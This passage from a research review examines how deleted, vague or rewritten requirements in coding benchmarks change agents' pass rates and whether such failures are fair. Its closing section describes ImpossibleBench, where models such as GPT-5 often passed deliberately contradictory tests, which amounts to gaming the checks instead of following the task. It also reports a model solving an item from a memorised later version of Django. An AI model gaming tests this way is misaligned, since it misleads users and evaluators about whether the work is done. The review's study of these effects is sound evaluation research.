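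This is consistent with much of RealSWE's 8-point loss coming from Pro's Requirements, but doesn't prove it. The two teams used different models and sorted the text differently, and with 65 reports, the interval is wide enough to include a real loss. RealSWE also has no separate field for suggested fixes. If some ended up under desired behaviour, part of the 8-point loss would come from losing those hints.

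Researchers could settle much of this with the existing results. Splitting the results by benchmark would show whether the loss is concentrated in Pro. The eight-point drop is a net loss of only about 15 bug fixes per model, few enough for people to read the failed patches and judge whether each one did what the shortened request asked.

### Stronger models

Kim and colleagues tested seven models but not the strongest available at the time, and they name GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing. The best of the seven solved 53.9 percent of the original items. By comparison, OpenAI reports that the best scores on Pro's public items rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

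A stronger agent might infer the desired behaviour from the project's documentation or similar code nearby. The loss would then shrink, which would suggest that the weaker models had missed that evidence. If the loss stayed at 8 points, missing information would be the more likely cause.

Memorisation complicates that comparison. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified items that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. As on HumanEval, remembered solutions could hide the effect of deleting information from the task description, so strong models would also need testing on newer items. Kim and colleagues' results don't cover agents that can ask the user for missing information.

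### What makes an issue hard in the first place

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) seems at first to contradict RealSWE. Al-Haque and Johnson didn't change any task descriptions. They took existing results for 45,769 repository tasks, which the model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted an average of 4.8 times each, and tried to predict which tasks it had solved at least once.

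They measured the accuracy of their predictions with AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Task description | 0.599 |
| Repository, such as its size and number of folders | 0.839 |
| Reference patch, such as its length and number of separate edits | 0.846 |
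| Repository and patch | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

Once the predictor had information about the patch and the repository, adding the description barely improved its predictions. Rewriting a description could still have an effect. Al-Haque and Johnson measured mainly length and grammar, such as the number of pronouns per sentence and how deeply clauses are nested, and didn't record whether a description stated the desired behaviour. Their weak result for language is therefore compatible with RealSWE, where style also made little difference.

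The two studies also answer different questions. Patch size can explain why one task is harder than another, but it stays the same when someone rewrites the description, so it can't explain a change in pass rate between two versions of one task. A sentence that raises a task's pass rate by 8 points may predict little about success across thousands of tasks if most descriptions contain it, or if reporters write it more often for difficult bugs. Bruno and colleagues found a similar complication in their observational data, where longer reports went with fewer successful repairs, possibly because long reports describe harder bugs.

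The repository's AUC may also be too high as a measure of how much size and structure matter. Al-Haque and Johnson randomly assigned individual tasks from 1,553 repositories to training and test sets, so most repositories would have had tasks in both. The predictor could therefore learn to identify a repository from its file counts and base its predictions on how often the model had succeeded on that repository's training tasks. Keeping all of a repository's tasks in one set would prevent this. Kim and colleagues similarly treat each repository as a single unit when calculating their intervals.

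Descriptions mattered more to the predictions for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one feature of the description was among the five largest influences on the prediction for 70.3 percent of those tasks, compared with 26.8 percent of the easiest and 6.8 percent of the hardest. Wording plausibly matters mostly when an agent could either pass or fail, but some of this pattern follows from how the groups were formed. The predictor rates a task very easy or very hard when features of its patch and repository strongly favor one outcome. The middle group therefore consists largely of tasks where those influences are small or cancel out, so almost any other feature can reach the top five.

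## Deleting information and judging the loss by repeated trials: LHAW

RealSWE measures how much each kind of information matters on average, but the same kind can be essential in one task and useless in another. *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows; Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classified each deletion separately. An agent attempted every shortened task several times, and the team labelled the deletion according to the results. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and benchmarks for AI. They released 285 variants of tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use external tools.

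### Choosing what to delete

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, first picks out segments of the task description that each hold one piece of information, such as a file name or a threshold. It labels each segment as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule or method), an input (where to find data), or context (background such as jargon or business rules).

The model also gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they give a priority for removal:

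priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. The name of an input file may be just as critical, but an agent could find it by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 0.5.

The model can delete a segment or replace it with vague words or a generic phrase. One TheAgentCompany task requires spreadsheet headers in sky blue (#87CEEB) and horizontally centred values. In the vague version, the colour becomes "a specific shade of blue", and in the generic version it becomes "an appropriate color". Deletion removes the colour and turns the centring instruction into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which imposes no requirement. All the released variants delete one or two segments.

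Deleting a segment doesn't always remove the information. In a payroll task, the model deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the variant still requires a column headed "Total Earnings". LHAW uses repeated trials to find cases like this.

### Four classes of deletion

Let n be the number of trials, usually three, and c the number that succeed. Each trial also has an end state, which is the list of checkpoints it passed and failed. In SWE-Bench Pro the checkpoints are the tests that a correct patch should turn from failing to passing. The definitions use c and the number of distinct end states:

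| Class | Successes (c) | Distinct end states |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 0 | Any number |
| Divergent | At least 1 | More than 1 |
| Benign | At least 1 | 1 |
| New task | 0 | 1 |

The documentation for Scale AI's *LHAW* code defines the middle two categories more simply. A variant is benign if the agent succeeds every time and divergent if it succeeds only sometimes.

The new-task class covers deletions that leave a complete but different request. In Pu and colleagues' example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". An agent that lists every user follows the new request but fails the original check in the same way every time. The team discards such variants.

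Every new task also meets the definition of outcome-critical, because c is 0 in both categories. So when all the trials fail with the same end state, Gemini 3 Flash reads the agent's final messages and judges whether all the trials reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the shortened task exactly as written. If both are true, the variant is classified as a new task, and otherwise as outcome-critical.

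This rule misses new tasks that have many right answers. Without the colour code, the spreadsheet task only requires changing the headers' background, so any new colour is correct. If three trials produce three different new colours, all of them follow the instruction, but the variant counts as outcome-critical because the answers differ.

### The 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany

Pu and colleagues made 233 candidate deletions from 13 TheAgentCompany tasks and ran the trials with Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested the other two kinds of edit:

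| Edit | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 | 29.6 |
| Made vague | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Made generic | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 | 27.5 |

Vague wording did more harm than deletion. The team suggests that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make confident wrong guesses.

The figure of 146 overstates how many deletions caused failure. For 4 of the 13 tasks, no reference model had succeeded even with the full description, so almost any deletion from those tasks would give c = 0. If the candidates were spread evenly over the tasks, about 72 of the 233 came from those four. The 40 outcome-critical variants that the team released for this benchmark have the same problem. Gemini 3 Flash had solved only 63 percent of the original tasks from which they were made. For the rest, its failure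 on the variant doesn't show whether the deletion mattered.

Complete success on TheAgentCompany is rare, so Pu and colleagues accepted unsolved tasks if agents passed at least half the checkpoints on average. For these tasks, it would have been better to base the classes on a comparison of checkpoints before and after the deletion.

### SWE-Bench Pro with and without questions

The team filtered SWE-Bench Pro more strictly, keeping only tasks that had at least three checkpoint tests and that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. This left 100 of the 731 public tasks. The final set has 100 variants, made from 75 of those tasks.

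Each model attempted every variant three times without help and three times with a tool for asking the user questions. Another model, GPT-4.1 by default, played the user. It had the original description and the deleted text, and its instructions were to supply whatever was missing. The scores are pass@3, the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Original | Variant | Variant with question tool | Trials with a question (%) |
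|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 91.0 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's recovery helps separate the effect of missing information from the effect of changed wording. The user's answer supplies the missing information but doesn't fix any odd sentences in the shortened text. If the model then passes, the missing information was probably what it needed. The pass also shows that the model could do the task and that the tests accept its solution. GPT-5.2 went from solving none of the 31 outcome-critical variants to solving 22, which accounts for its whole 22-point gain.

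A model that doesn't recover provides much less evidence. Sonnet 4.5 lost 17 points and regained none, but it asked a question in only 11 percent of trials. The missing information may still have caused the whole loss, since the model rarely asked for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), people put three to five gaps into each of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.7 percent of these tasks with all the answers supplied and 5.3 percent when it had to ask for them. It asked about only 36 percent of the gaps.

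Agents are especially unlikely to ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect exists. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted restrictions, such as limits on which data an agent may access, from 48 workflow tasks. Agents finished the work about as often as before (77.5 percent of runs, against 77.0), but their success rate fell from 76.5 percent to zero because the graders still enforced the restrictions. To estimate how much asking questions could have recovered, the team took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the agent's average success rate under the full description. The estimate was only 3.2 percent, even though the missing rules had caused the entire loss.

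### The question tool as a second change

The question tool also comes with new instructions, which tell the agent that an automatic grader will check for exact answers, that the task may be missing critical information, and that it should ask for missing details. Even an agent that asks nothing might work more carefully after reading this. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the average share of checkpoints it passed rose from 43.5 to 50.5 percent. The warning may have helped, or the rise may be chance. Running the original descriptions with the same tool and warning would have separated these effects from the value of the answers.

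Small changes to the instructions also affect how much a model recovers. With the same information deleted, Sonnet 4.5's checkpoint score on MCP-Atlas rose by 25.6 points when a note described the user as waiting for questions in a live session, and by 16.7 points when the note described a busy user whom the agent should rarely interrupt.

Part of GPT-5.2's recovery could also be regression to the mean. Without the tool, it scored exactly 0 percent on the outcome-critical variants and 100 percent on the divergent and benign ones, which suggests that its own trials were used to classify the variants. Luck is unlikely to explain all 22 recoveries, because that would require nearly all 31 variants to be borderline ones that happened to fail three times. A second set of trials without the tool would show how many recoveries luck explains.

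### Handing the deleted text back

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed the agent's choice of whether to ask. They took 84 of the LHAW variants, disabled the question tool and inserted the deleted information as a message from the user partway through the work. These are the pass@3 results for the 18 SWE-Bench Pro variants, in percent, pooled over three models:

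| Deleted information | Original | Variant | Restored early | Restored late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 83 | 46 | 86 | 71 |
| Constraint | 81 | 56 | 81 | 68 |
| Input | 83 | 63 | 100 | 75 |
| Context | 67 | 75 | 92 | 92 |

"Early" means about 10 percent of the way through the number of actions the model needed with the full description, and "late" means 90 percent. For goals, constraints and inputs, restoring the information early brought the score back to at least its original level. This is better evidence that the missing information caused the losses than GPT-5.2's recovery is, because every agent received the information. Each restored score comes from only 12 to 31 pairs of model and variant, and some results are clearly noise, such as agents doing better without the context than with it.

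An agent that asks the right question too late may still fail, which also limits what recovery can show. On MCP-Atlas, restoring a deleted goal early raised pass@3 from 40 to 78 percent, but restoring it 70 percent of the way through or later made no difference. The conversation itself can also cause errors. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user reveals the requirements gradually, agents introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements as feedback accumulated.

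### Why the average drop is not a typical cost

On the SWE-Bench Pro variants, GPT-5.2's pass@3 was 19 points lower than on the originals. The size of this drop depends on how many variants of each class Pu and colleagues chose to include, so it doesn't estimate how much a typical omission lowers the score. Their set has 31 outcome-critical, 34 divergent and 35 benign variants. GPT-5.2 solved all the divergent and benign variants and none of the outcome-critical ones, so its score was 69.0 (34 plus 35 out of 100).

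The code's documentation gives a different target mix for SWE-Bench Pro: 50 percent outcome-critical, 30 percent divergent and 20 percent benign. With that mix, GPT-5.2 would have scored 50 percent and its drop would have been about twice as large. Sonnet 4.5, which solved 45, 88 and 100 percent of the three classes, would have scored about 69 percent instead of 79. Neither mix is based on a count of what real users leave out, and the pipeline favours segments whose loss should do the most harm.

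The choice of tasks also affects the size of the drop. On SWE-Bench Pro, the three reference models had solved every task during selection, but their reported scores on the originals range from 88.0 to 96.0 percent. The team presumably ran the originals again, which would remove most of the luck involved in selection. On MCP-Atlas, however, all three models used for selection scored exactly 100 percent on the originals, while the other two scored 87 and 93 percent. If the 100s come from the selection runs, they probably exaggerate the drop, as in the LeetCode study of synonyms.

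Selecting variants by their results can make missing information look helpful. GPT-5.2 solved 100 percent of the divergent variants but 84 percent of the original tasks they were made from. If GPT-5.2's own trials were used to classify the variants, the 100 percent was guaranteed, because a variant counts as divergent only if at least one trial succeeds.

### When another agent runs the trials

A variant's class describes how one agent did on it. Without asking any questions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 14 of the 31 outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro variants, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 8. If Sonnet 4.5 had run the trials, those 14 would have been classed as divergent or benign. Sonnet 4.5 also failed about 4 of the 34 divergent variants in all three attempts, and those could have become outcome-critical.

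The number of trials also affects how a variant is classified. An agent that solves a variant in 20 percent of attempts has a 51 percent chance of failing all three of three trials, but only an 11 percent chance of failing all ten of ten. More trials would therefore move some variants from outcome-critical to divergent even if the agent stayed the same.

Whether a variant counts as outcome-critical also depends on the rest of the set-up. Pu and colleagues selected the MCP-Atlas tasks because their reference models could solve them. In Gulati and colleagues' later runs, agents solved 12 percent of the MCP-Atlas constraint tasks, both with the full description and with the constraint deleted. Most of these variants would count as outcome-critical in those runs, although restoring the deleted text barely helped.

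Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four agent programs, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. With incomplete descriptions, switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five with full descriptions but the lowest with incomplete ones. Whether a deletion is critical may therefore depend on the combination of model and agent program.

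Agents have also improved a great deal since the LHAW trials. The Scale Labs leaderboard for a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro lists Opus 5 at 99.4 percent. A stronger agent could infer some missing requirements from the project, making deletions that were critical in the trials benign. It could not infer a choice that only the user knows, such as the exact shade of blue for a header.

Relabelling the variants for a new agent is fairly cheap. Three trials of all 285 would take 855 runs. Gulati and colleagues paid about $4,200 for 6,348 runs, or 66 cents each. At that rate, 855 runs would cost under $600, though newer models may cost more to run.

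## When a rewritten description is no longer the task its tests check

Pu and colleagues discarded a variant if the deletion left a complete description of a different task. Most rewriting experiments skip this step and run the original tests on every program, counting each failure as a loss even when the new description is of a different task. Whether that count is fair depends on whether programs that fit the new description would also pass the old tests.

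### What a pass and a failure mean

As before, A(d) is the set of admissible programs for description d, and T is the set of programs that pass the item's tests. Suppose the original item is sound, so that every program in A(d) passes. An edit to the description can leave the same set of admissible programs, a larger set, a different set or no admissible programs. The last three examples below come from Larbi and colleagues' variants.

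| Admissible programs after the edit | Example | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same set | A faithful paraphrase | The program does what both versions ask, as far as the tests check | The model made a mistake |
| A larger set | "Get items" replaces "get the n smallest items" | The model arrived at the tested behaviour by inference, luck or memory | A mistake, or an admissible program that the tests reject |
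| A different set | Small letters become capitals and capitals stay, where the original swapped both | The program departs from the new description | Possibly a correct answer to the new description |
| None | The n smallest items, "but return one item only" | The program disregards part of the description | Nothing about programming skill |

GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter, which OpenAI documented, is an example of a pass from memory.

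A larger set is not always unfair. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, point out that some MBPP descriptions name a method that the tests never check. One asks for a function that finds certain sequences of letters "using regex", meaning with a regular expression, a formula for matching text. Deleting those two words admits programs that match the letters some other way, but these programs can pass too. A failure is certain to be the model's mistake whenever

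A(d′) ⊆ T

that is, whenever every program that fits the new description passes the tests. A(d′) doesn't have to equal A(d) for this.

Many real items break the condition before anyone edits them. In OpenAI's audit of 138 hard items from SWE-bench Verified, 35.5 percent had tests that enforce unstated details of the implementation, and 18.8 percent had tests for functions that the description never mentions. One item comes from a code change that fixed three faults in the mathematical function `nthroot_mod`, but its description covers only one of the three faults its tests check. A perfect paraphrase of that description would be just as unfair as the original. In a paired comparison, the unfairness affects both versions equally, but an item that models fail with either description can't show any effect of the edit.

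### How often a perfect reader would pass

Suppose a description has k equally plausible readings and the tests accept only one. Let q_j be the chance that the model chooses reading j, and r_j the chance that reading j is the one the tests accept. The chance of a pass is then at most

q_1 r_1 + q_2 r_2 + … + q_k r_k

If every r_j is 1/k, this sum is 1/k whatever the model does, because the q_j add up to 1. A perfect reader who has to guess passes an item with two readings half the time and an item with four readings a quarter of the time. If a share u of a benchmark's items have k readings each and the rest are clear, the highest score a perfect programmer can expect is

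(1 − u) + u/k

If half the items in a benchmark have two valid readings and the tests accept only one, a model that picks between them at random and makes no other errors would pass 75 percent of the items on average. An experiment that introduced this ambiguity into a benchmark of clear items would therefore record a 25-point loss, even though the model never misread a description.

When a task description can be read in more than one way, the readings are seldom equally plausible. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 kinds of task whose descriptions leave exactly one choice open. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the remaining numbers in their original order (rule A) or putting them in ascending order (rule B). They made six versions of each kind, with different inputs, and ran five open models on all 120 tasks.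 Given only the description, Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs that followed rule A in 81.4 percent of cases and rule B in 14.7 percent.

The model's programs would score 81.4 percent if the tests enforced rule A and 14.7 percent if they enforced rule B. The average is 48 percent, just under the ceiling of 50. So the ceiling applies to the average over the readings a benchmark's author might have intended. The score on any particular item depends on whether the author chose the reading the model uses by default. The model could program either rule, since it followed each one every time the description stated it.

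Deleting a requirement appears to lower the pass rate more when the requirement is hard to guess. If most people would have assumed it anyway, the model will usually supply it and the pass rate will fall only a little. If it is unusual, such as multiplying only the odd digits of a number, nearly every honest attempt will fail.

Another attempt gives the model another chance to guess the reading that the tests check only if it varies its interpretation. If a description had two equally likely readings and the model guessed independently on each of five attempts, it would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of passing at least once. Models tend to repeat their default reading instead, which is one reason 25 attempts helped Sonnet 4.5 so little on incomplete descriptions.

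### The k-avoiding array

The set A(d′) depends on the whole prompt, not just the edited sentence. LiveCodeBench item 2811 shows why. The program receives two whole numbers, n and k, and must find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. For n = 5 and k = 4, the answer is 18, the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. This list skips 3 because 1 + 3 = 4.

Akli and colleagues give this item as an example of constraint removal. Their edit deletes the words "distinct positive", so the array can contain any integers. The sum then has no minimum, because any five different integers below −1,000 avoid a pair that adds up to 4, and choosing smaller ones always lowers the sum. No program is therefore admissible under the edited sentence alone.

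But the prompt still includes two samples, with outputs 18 and 3. The table compares them with the answers under four readings of the text:

| Reading | n = 5, k = 4 | n = 2, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any integers | No minimum | No minimum |
| Distinct integers, zero allowed | 14 | 1 |
| Positive integers, repeats allowed | 5 | 2 |
| Distinct positive integers | 18 | 3 |

The original task is the only natural reading that fits both samples, although a program could return 18 and 3 for these inputs and nonsense for the rest. The full prompt therefore still describes the task that the tests check, and a model that fails it has made a mistake, even if an understandable one. In the `intersperse` variant, by contrast, the remaining example excludes only some of the wrong readings.

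The same paper's vaguer version of item 2811 has the opposite fault. It was supposed to keep every constraint, but it changed "distinct positive integers" to "different positive numbers". Positive numbers include fractions, and the sum of five tiny fractions can be arbitrarily close to zero, so again there is no minimum. Few readers would read it that way, and a sample with the output 18 rules it out, but a literal comparison of the sentences would still mark this edit as a change of task.

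A model may not use the samples in a description even when they settle its meaning. Liang and colleagues also gave the models three example inputs with outputs that followed either rule A or rule B, then tested the programs on new inputs. When the outputs followed rule B, 70.3 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's programs did too, compared with 21.1 percent when the prompt gave the same inputs without outputs. Its programs followed the right rule under both sets of examples on 65.8 percent of the tasks. The figure for the two weakest models was 11.1 percent, partly because they often couldn't program the rules even when the rules were stated. So if a rewritten description leaves a requirement only in an example, the requirement is still part of the task, but many models will miss it.

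When a prompt has both prose and examples, deleting something from one part changes the task only if no other part supplies it. Liang and colleagues removed all the public examples from 175 LiveCodeBench problems but kept the prose, and no model's score changed by more than about 2 points, which is within the noise. The prose presumably already specified what the examples illustrated.

### Ways to decide whether the task is the same

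The usual way to check an edited description is to ask a person or a language model whether the edit changed the meaning. Readers notice errors that no automatic check of the text would, such as the NLPerturbator synonym that turned "odd" numbers into "queer" ones. Yang and colleagues gave their readers an unusually strict standard, under which an edit had to keep the original behaviour plausible and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Checking and revising 1,312 variants took over 246 hours, or about 11 minutes each.

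Even so, the variant that drops the word "odd" from the digit-product item passed, although read plainly it describes a different task. This may be because each reader compared the variant with the original, and someone who has just read "odd digits" can easily accept that as a possible meaning of the shorter sentence. A reader who saw only the new text would be a better judge of what it suggests.

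Another criterion is whether the reference solution is still a correct answer to the new description. Richter and Papadakis include this criterion in their definition of under-specification, which requires P* to be in I(d), where P* is the intended program and I(d) is the set of readings that description d allows. The contradictory letter-case variant fails this criterion because the reference solution swaps the case of both capital and lowercase letters, while the new description includes an instruction to leave capitals alone. Checking this requires reading the description, since the tests haven't changed and the reference solution passes them whatever the new description is.

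The weakness of this criterion is that vague text satisfies it best. If a description asked only for "a function", every reference solution in the benchmark would be correct. The criterion also excludes some of the descriptions that Richter and Papadakis used. Their contradictory variants include requests for n items that also demand a single item. No program fits such a request, so P* can't be among its readings.

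A stricter criterion is whether the prompt still determines the behaviour that the tests check (A(d′) ⊆ T). Meeting this criterion is what makes a failure count against the model, but applying it takes a lot of work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each task description from the tests and was told to state the behaviour and edge cases and add nothing that the tests didn't cover. Two models then tried to solve each task without seeing the tests. If both failed, two other models looked for tested behaviour that was missing from the description. Even so, 22.7 percent of the descriptions were rewritten in a later review.

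Blind solving avoids hindsight. A solver who passes without knowing the tests shows that the description can be enough, unless the solver remembers the project. A failure is less informative. In BOBA's first round, 575 descriptions went unsolved although the checks found nothing missing from them, and those tasks may just be hard.

How much a description settles also depends on what else the programmer can consult. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its checking agents the project's code, because nearby functions and conventions often answer a question that the request leaves open. It counted a prompt as under-specified only if the missing requirement was "not reasonably inferable". People can disagree about what is reasonable. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. The agent review, in which a researcher made the final judgment, classed 200 of them as broken, while the panels of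 five engineers classed 249 that way.

A description can also meet this criterion and still make the task easier. For example, PartialOrderEval's full description of the inverse Fourier transform supplies the algorithm. The criterion can therefore establish that a failure is fair, but not that two descriptions make the task equally hard.

### Agreement among repeated attempts

A check that takes less work is to have the model write several programs and compare their outputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output is correct, at least one of the programs is wrong, though matching outputs don't prove that either is right. The rate of disagreement between two random programs is therefore at most twice the error rate, so frequent disagreement proves frequent error without an answer key. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*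 (2025) develops such a bound formally. Across 16 models, disagreement alone detected two-thirds of the incorrect programs with no false alarms.

Disagreement between a model's programs is a less reliable sign that an edit has changed the task, because a weak model's programs also disagree. In Yang and colleagues' results, ambiguous descriptions doubled the share of GPT-4's program pairs that differed in which HumanEval tests they passed, from 14.1 to 28.3 percent. But Code Llama's errors hid any effect of the ambiguity on BigCodeBench, where its programs differed in 50.1 percent of pairs with the original descriptions and 47.6 percent with the ambiguous ones.

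Agreement among a model's programs is even weaker evidence, because they can all share the same unintended behaviour. Richter and Papadakis had three models write up to ten programs per description and grouped the programs by their outputs on the test inputs. If all ten fell into one group, they called the result semantic collapse. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is intended and detrimental otherwise. Sonnet 4.5's repeated answer to the MBPP item about the maximum value in a mixed list is a detrimental case.

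On the damaged MBPP descriptions, 50 to 73 percent of items collapsed, depending on the model and the defect. Detrimental collapse affected 10 to 16 percent of the original MBPP items and 23 to 55 percent of the damaged ones. For those items, all ten programs were identical and wrong, so a researcher who took agreement as a sign of a clear description would have judged the description clear.

Ten attempts also can't exclude a reading that the model adopts only sometimes. If k programs all behave alike, one can be 95 percent confident that the chance of the next one differing is at most ε, where

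k = log 0.05 / log(1 − ε)

ε is about 26 percent for k = 10 and 63 percent for k = 3, the number of trials LHAW usually ran before considering its new-task class. Reducing ε to 1 percent would take about 300 programs per item. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of that at more than $391 for one run of MBPP with Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per item.

Their study suggests that one could score an ambiguous item by whether the model's samples cover the possible readings, rather than by whether a program passes the old tests. For the mixed list, a model might produce one version that returns the largest integer and another that returns the largest number. Pass@1 gives no credit for producing both, even though the model would in effect have detected the ambiguity and could ask the user about it.

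The collapse rate doesn't quite measure coverage, however, because nobody listed the readings in I(d) for each item. Two groups of programs may represent two readings, or one reading and a bug. A single group is the right result if the new description has one plain reading, even though the collapse then counts as detrimental under the old tests. On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse affected 18 to 32 percent of the original items, and deleting a constraint did not raise the rate. Much of this collapse probably comes from hard problems that a model gets wrong the same way each time, rather than from overlooked readings.

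Liang and colleagues' tasks would allow a direct measurement, because both readings of each description are known and each has its own tests. They used greedy decoding, so their runs show each model's default reading but not the range of readings it can produce. Sampling 25 programs per description at a higher temperature would show how often a model's programs cover both readings.

### Tests that accept several readings

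If an edit enlarges the set of admissible programs, one remedy is to enlarge the set that passes. Uniyal and colleagues did this at Microsoft with a version of MBPP called MBUPP (Mostly Basic Underspecified Python Programs, in effect), where each item has several sets of tests. A program passes if it satisfies every test in at least one set, so the programs that pass are now

T′ = T_1 ∪ T_2 ∪ … ∪ T_m

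where T_i is the set of programs that pass the i-th set of tests.

One item asks for a function that converts a binary number to decimal. The original tests supply the number 100 and expect the number 4. The obvious short Python program works on the text "100" but crashes on the number 100, although the description permits either. MBUPP adds one set of tests with text as the input and another with text as the output. The item about letters and underscores originally required the function to return exactly "Found a match!", which can't be inferred from its description. The new tests accept a function that returns true or false, one that filters a list, or one that extracts the matching text.

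To find these alternatives, the team had a model write several programs for each description and inspected the ones that failed. If a program did what the description asked but took its inputs or returned its answer in another form, they added tests for that form. They also corrected and paraphrased the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of items each model solved at least once in 25 attempts from the description alone. The averages are across the five models.

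| Model | Original | New descriptions only | New tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66 | 64 | 90 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 68 | 92 | 94 |
| Mistral | 50 | 46 | 66 | 62 |
| Average of five | 63.6 | 60.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |

With the original descriptions, changing only the tests raised the average pass rate by 19 points. On nearly a fifth of the items, the models had been writing programs that the team considered acceptable but the original tests rejected. The 19-point gain is larger than most of the losses that other studies attribute to wording.

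The 45 percent jump the paper reports is GPT-4-turbo's relative gain from both changes together. The paper attributes the lower scores with new descriptions and old tests to memorised phrasing, but the evidence for this is thin. Every score in the paper's results is a multiple of 2 percent, which would fit a sample of 50 items. In that case, the average fall of 2.8 points is between one and two items per model.

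MBUPP's extra tests mostly cover differences of form, such as the order of the inputs or a list in place of a tuple. Tests like these wouldn't fix an experiment that deletes a substantive requirement. If the description said only "get items from a dataset", the benchmark would need a set of tests for every possible selection, and if it accepted them all it would measure almost nothing. The alternatives MBUPP accepts also come from programs that models happened to write, so a later model with an unusual but reasonable answer could still fail.

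The other way to restore the match is to narrow the description until it fits the original tests. Uniyal and colleagues sketch this too, in a companion set called MBOPP, where a request to find the similar elements in two lists of tuples gains the words "and return a tuple". Narrowing the description suits a study of whether a model follows exact instructions, while widening the tests is better for studying whether it can carry out a casual request.

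### Keeping the description and changing the tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, reversed the usual experiment. They left the descriptions of LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks alone and altered the tests so that no program could satisfy both. In the notation used here, they aimed for

A(d) ∩ T′ = ∅

where T′ is the set of programs that pass the altered tests. A pass then reveals that the model departed from the description, much as it does when someone rewrites a description into a different task and keeps the old tests. The important difference is that the agents could see the tests. They also had instructions to put the description first, so a pass couldn't be an innocent guess about what the user wanted.

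Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change alters a single expected value, such as requiring the answer 3 instead of 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. The ideal score on either is zero. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54 percent of the conflicting ones and 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

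The team kept a SWE-bench change only if the developers' original patch and an empty patch both failed the new tests. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They didn't run the check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

The check has the same gap as the reference-solution criterion for rewritten descriptions. It shows that one program that fits the description fails the altered tests, but the argument requires all such programs to fail. Suppose the original test looks for an exact error message that the GitHub issue never specifies. Changing the expected message makes the developers' patch fail, but an agent that adopts the new message hasn't contradicted anything in the issue. OpenAI's audit found that such unstated details are common in the tests for hard SWE-bench Verified items, so some of the passes on one-off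 SWE-bench tasks may be legitimate. Passes on conflicting tests are better evidence of a violation, because no ordinary program can return two different results for the same input. GPT-5 still passed more than half of the tasks with conflicting tests.

Checking that the original patch fails the altered tests doesn't catch broken test files, because the patch fails those too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files didn't compile, crashed on loading or lacked a file they needed. These faults would tend to lower the measured rate, since an agent can't pass tests that never run, whereas tests for unstated details would raise it.
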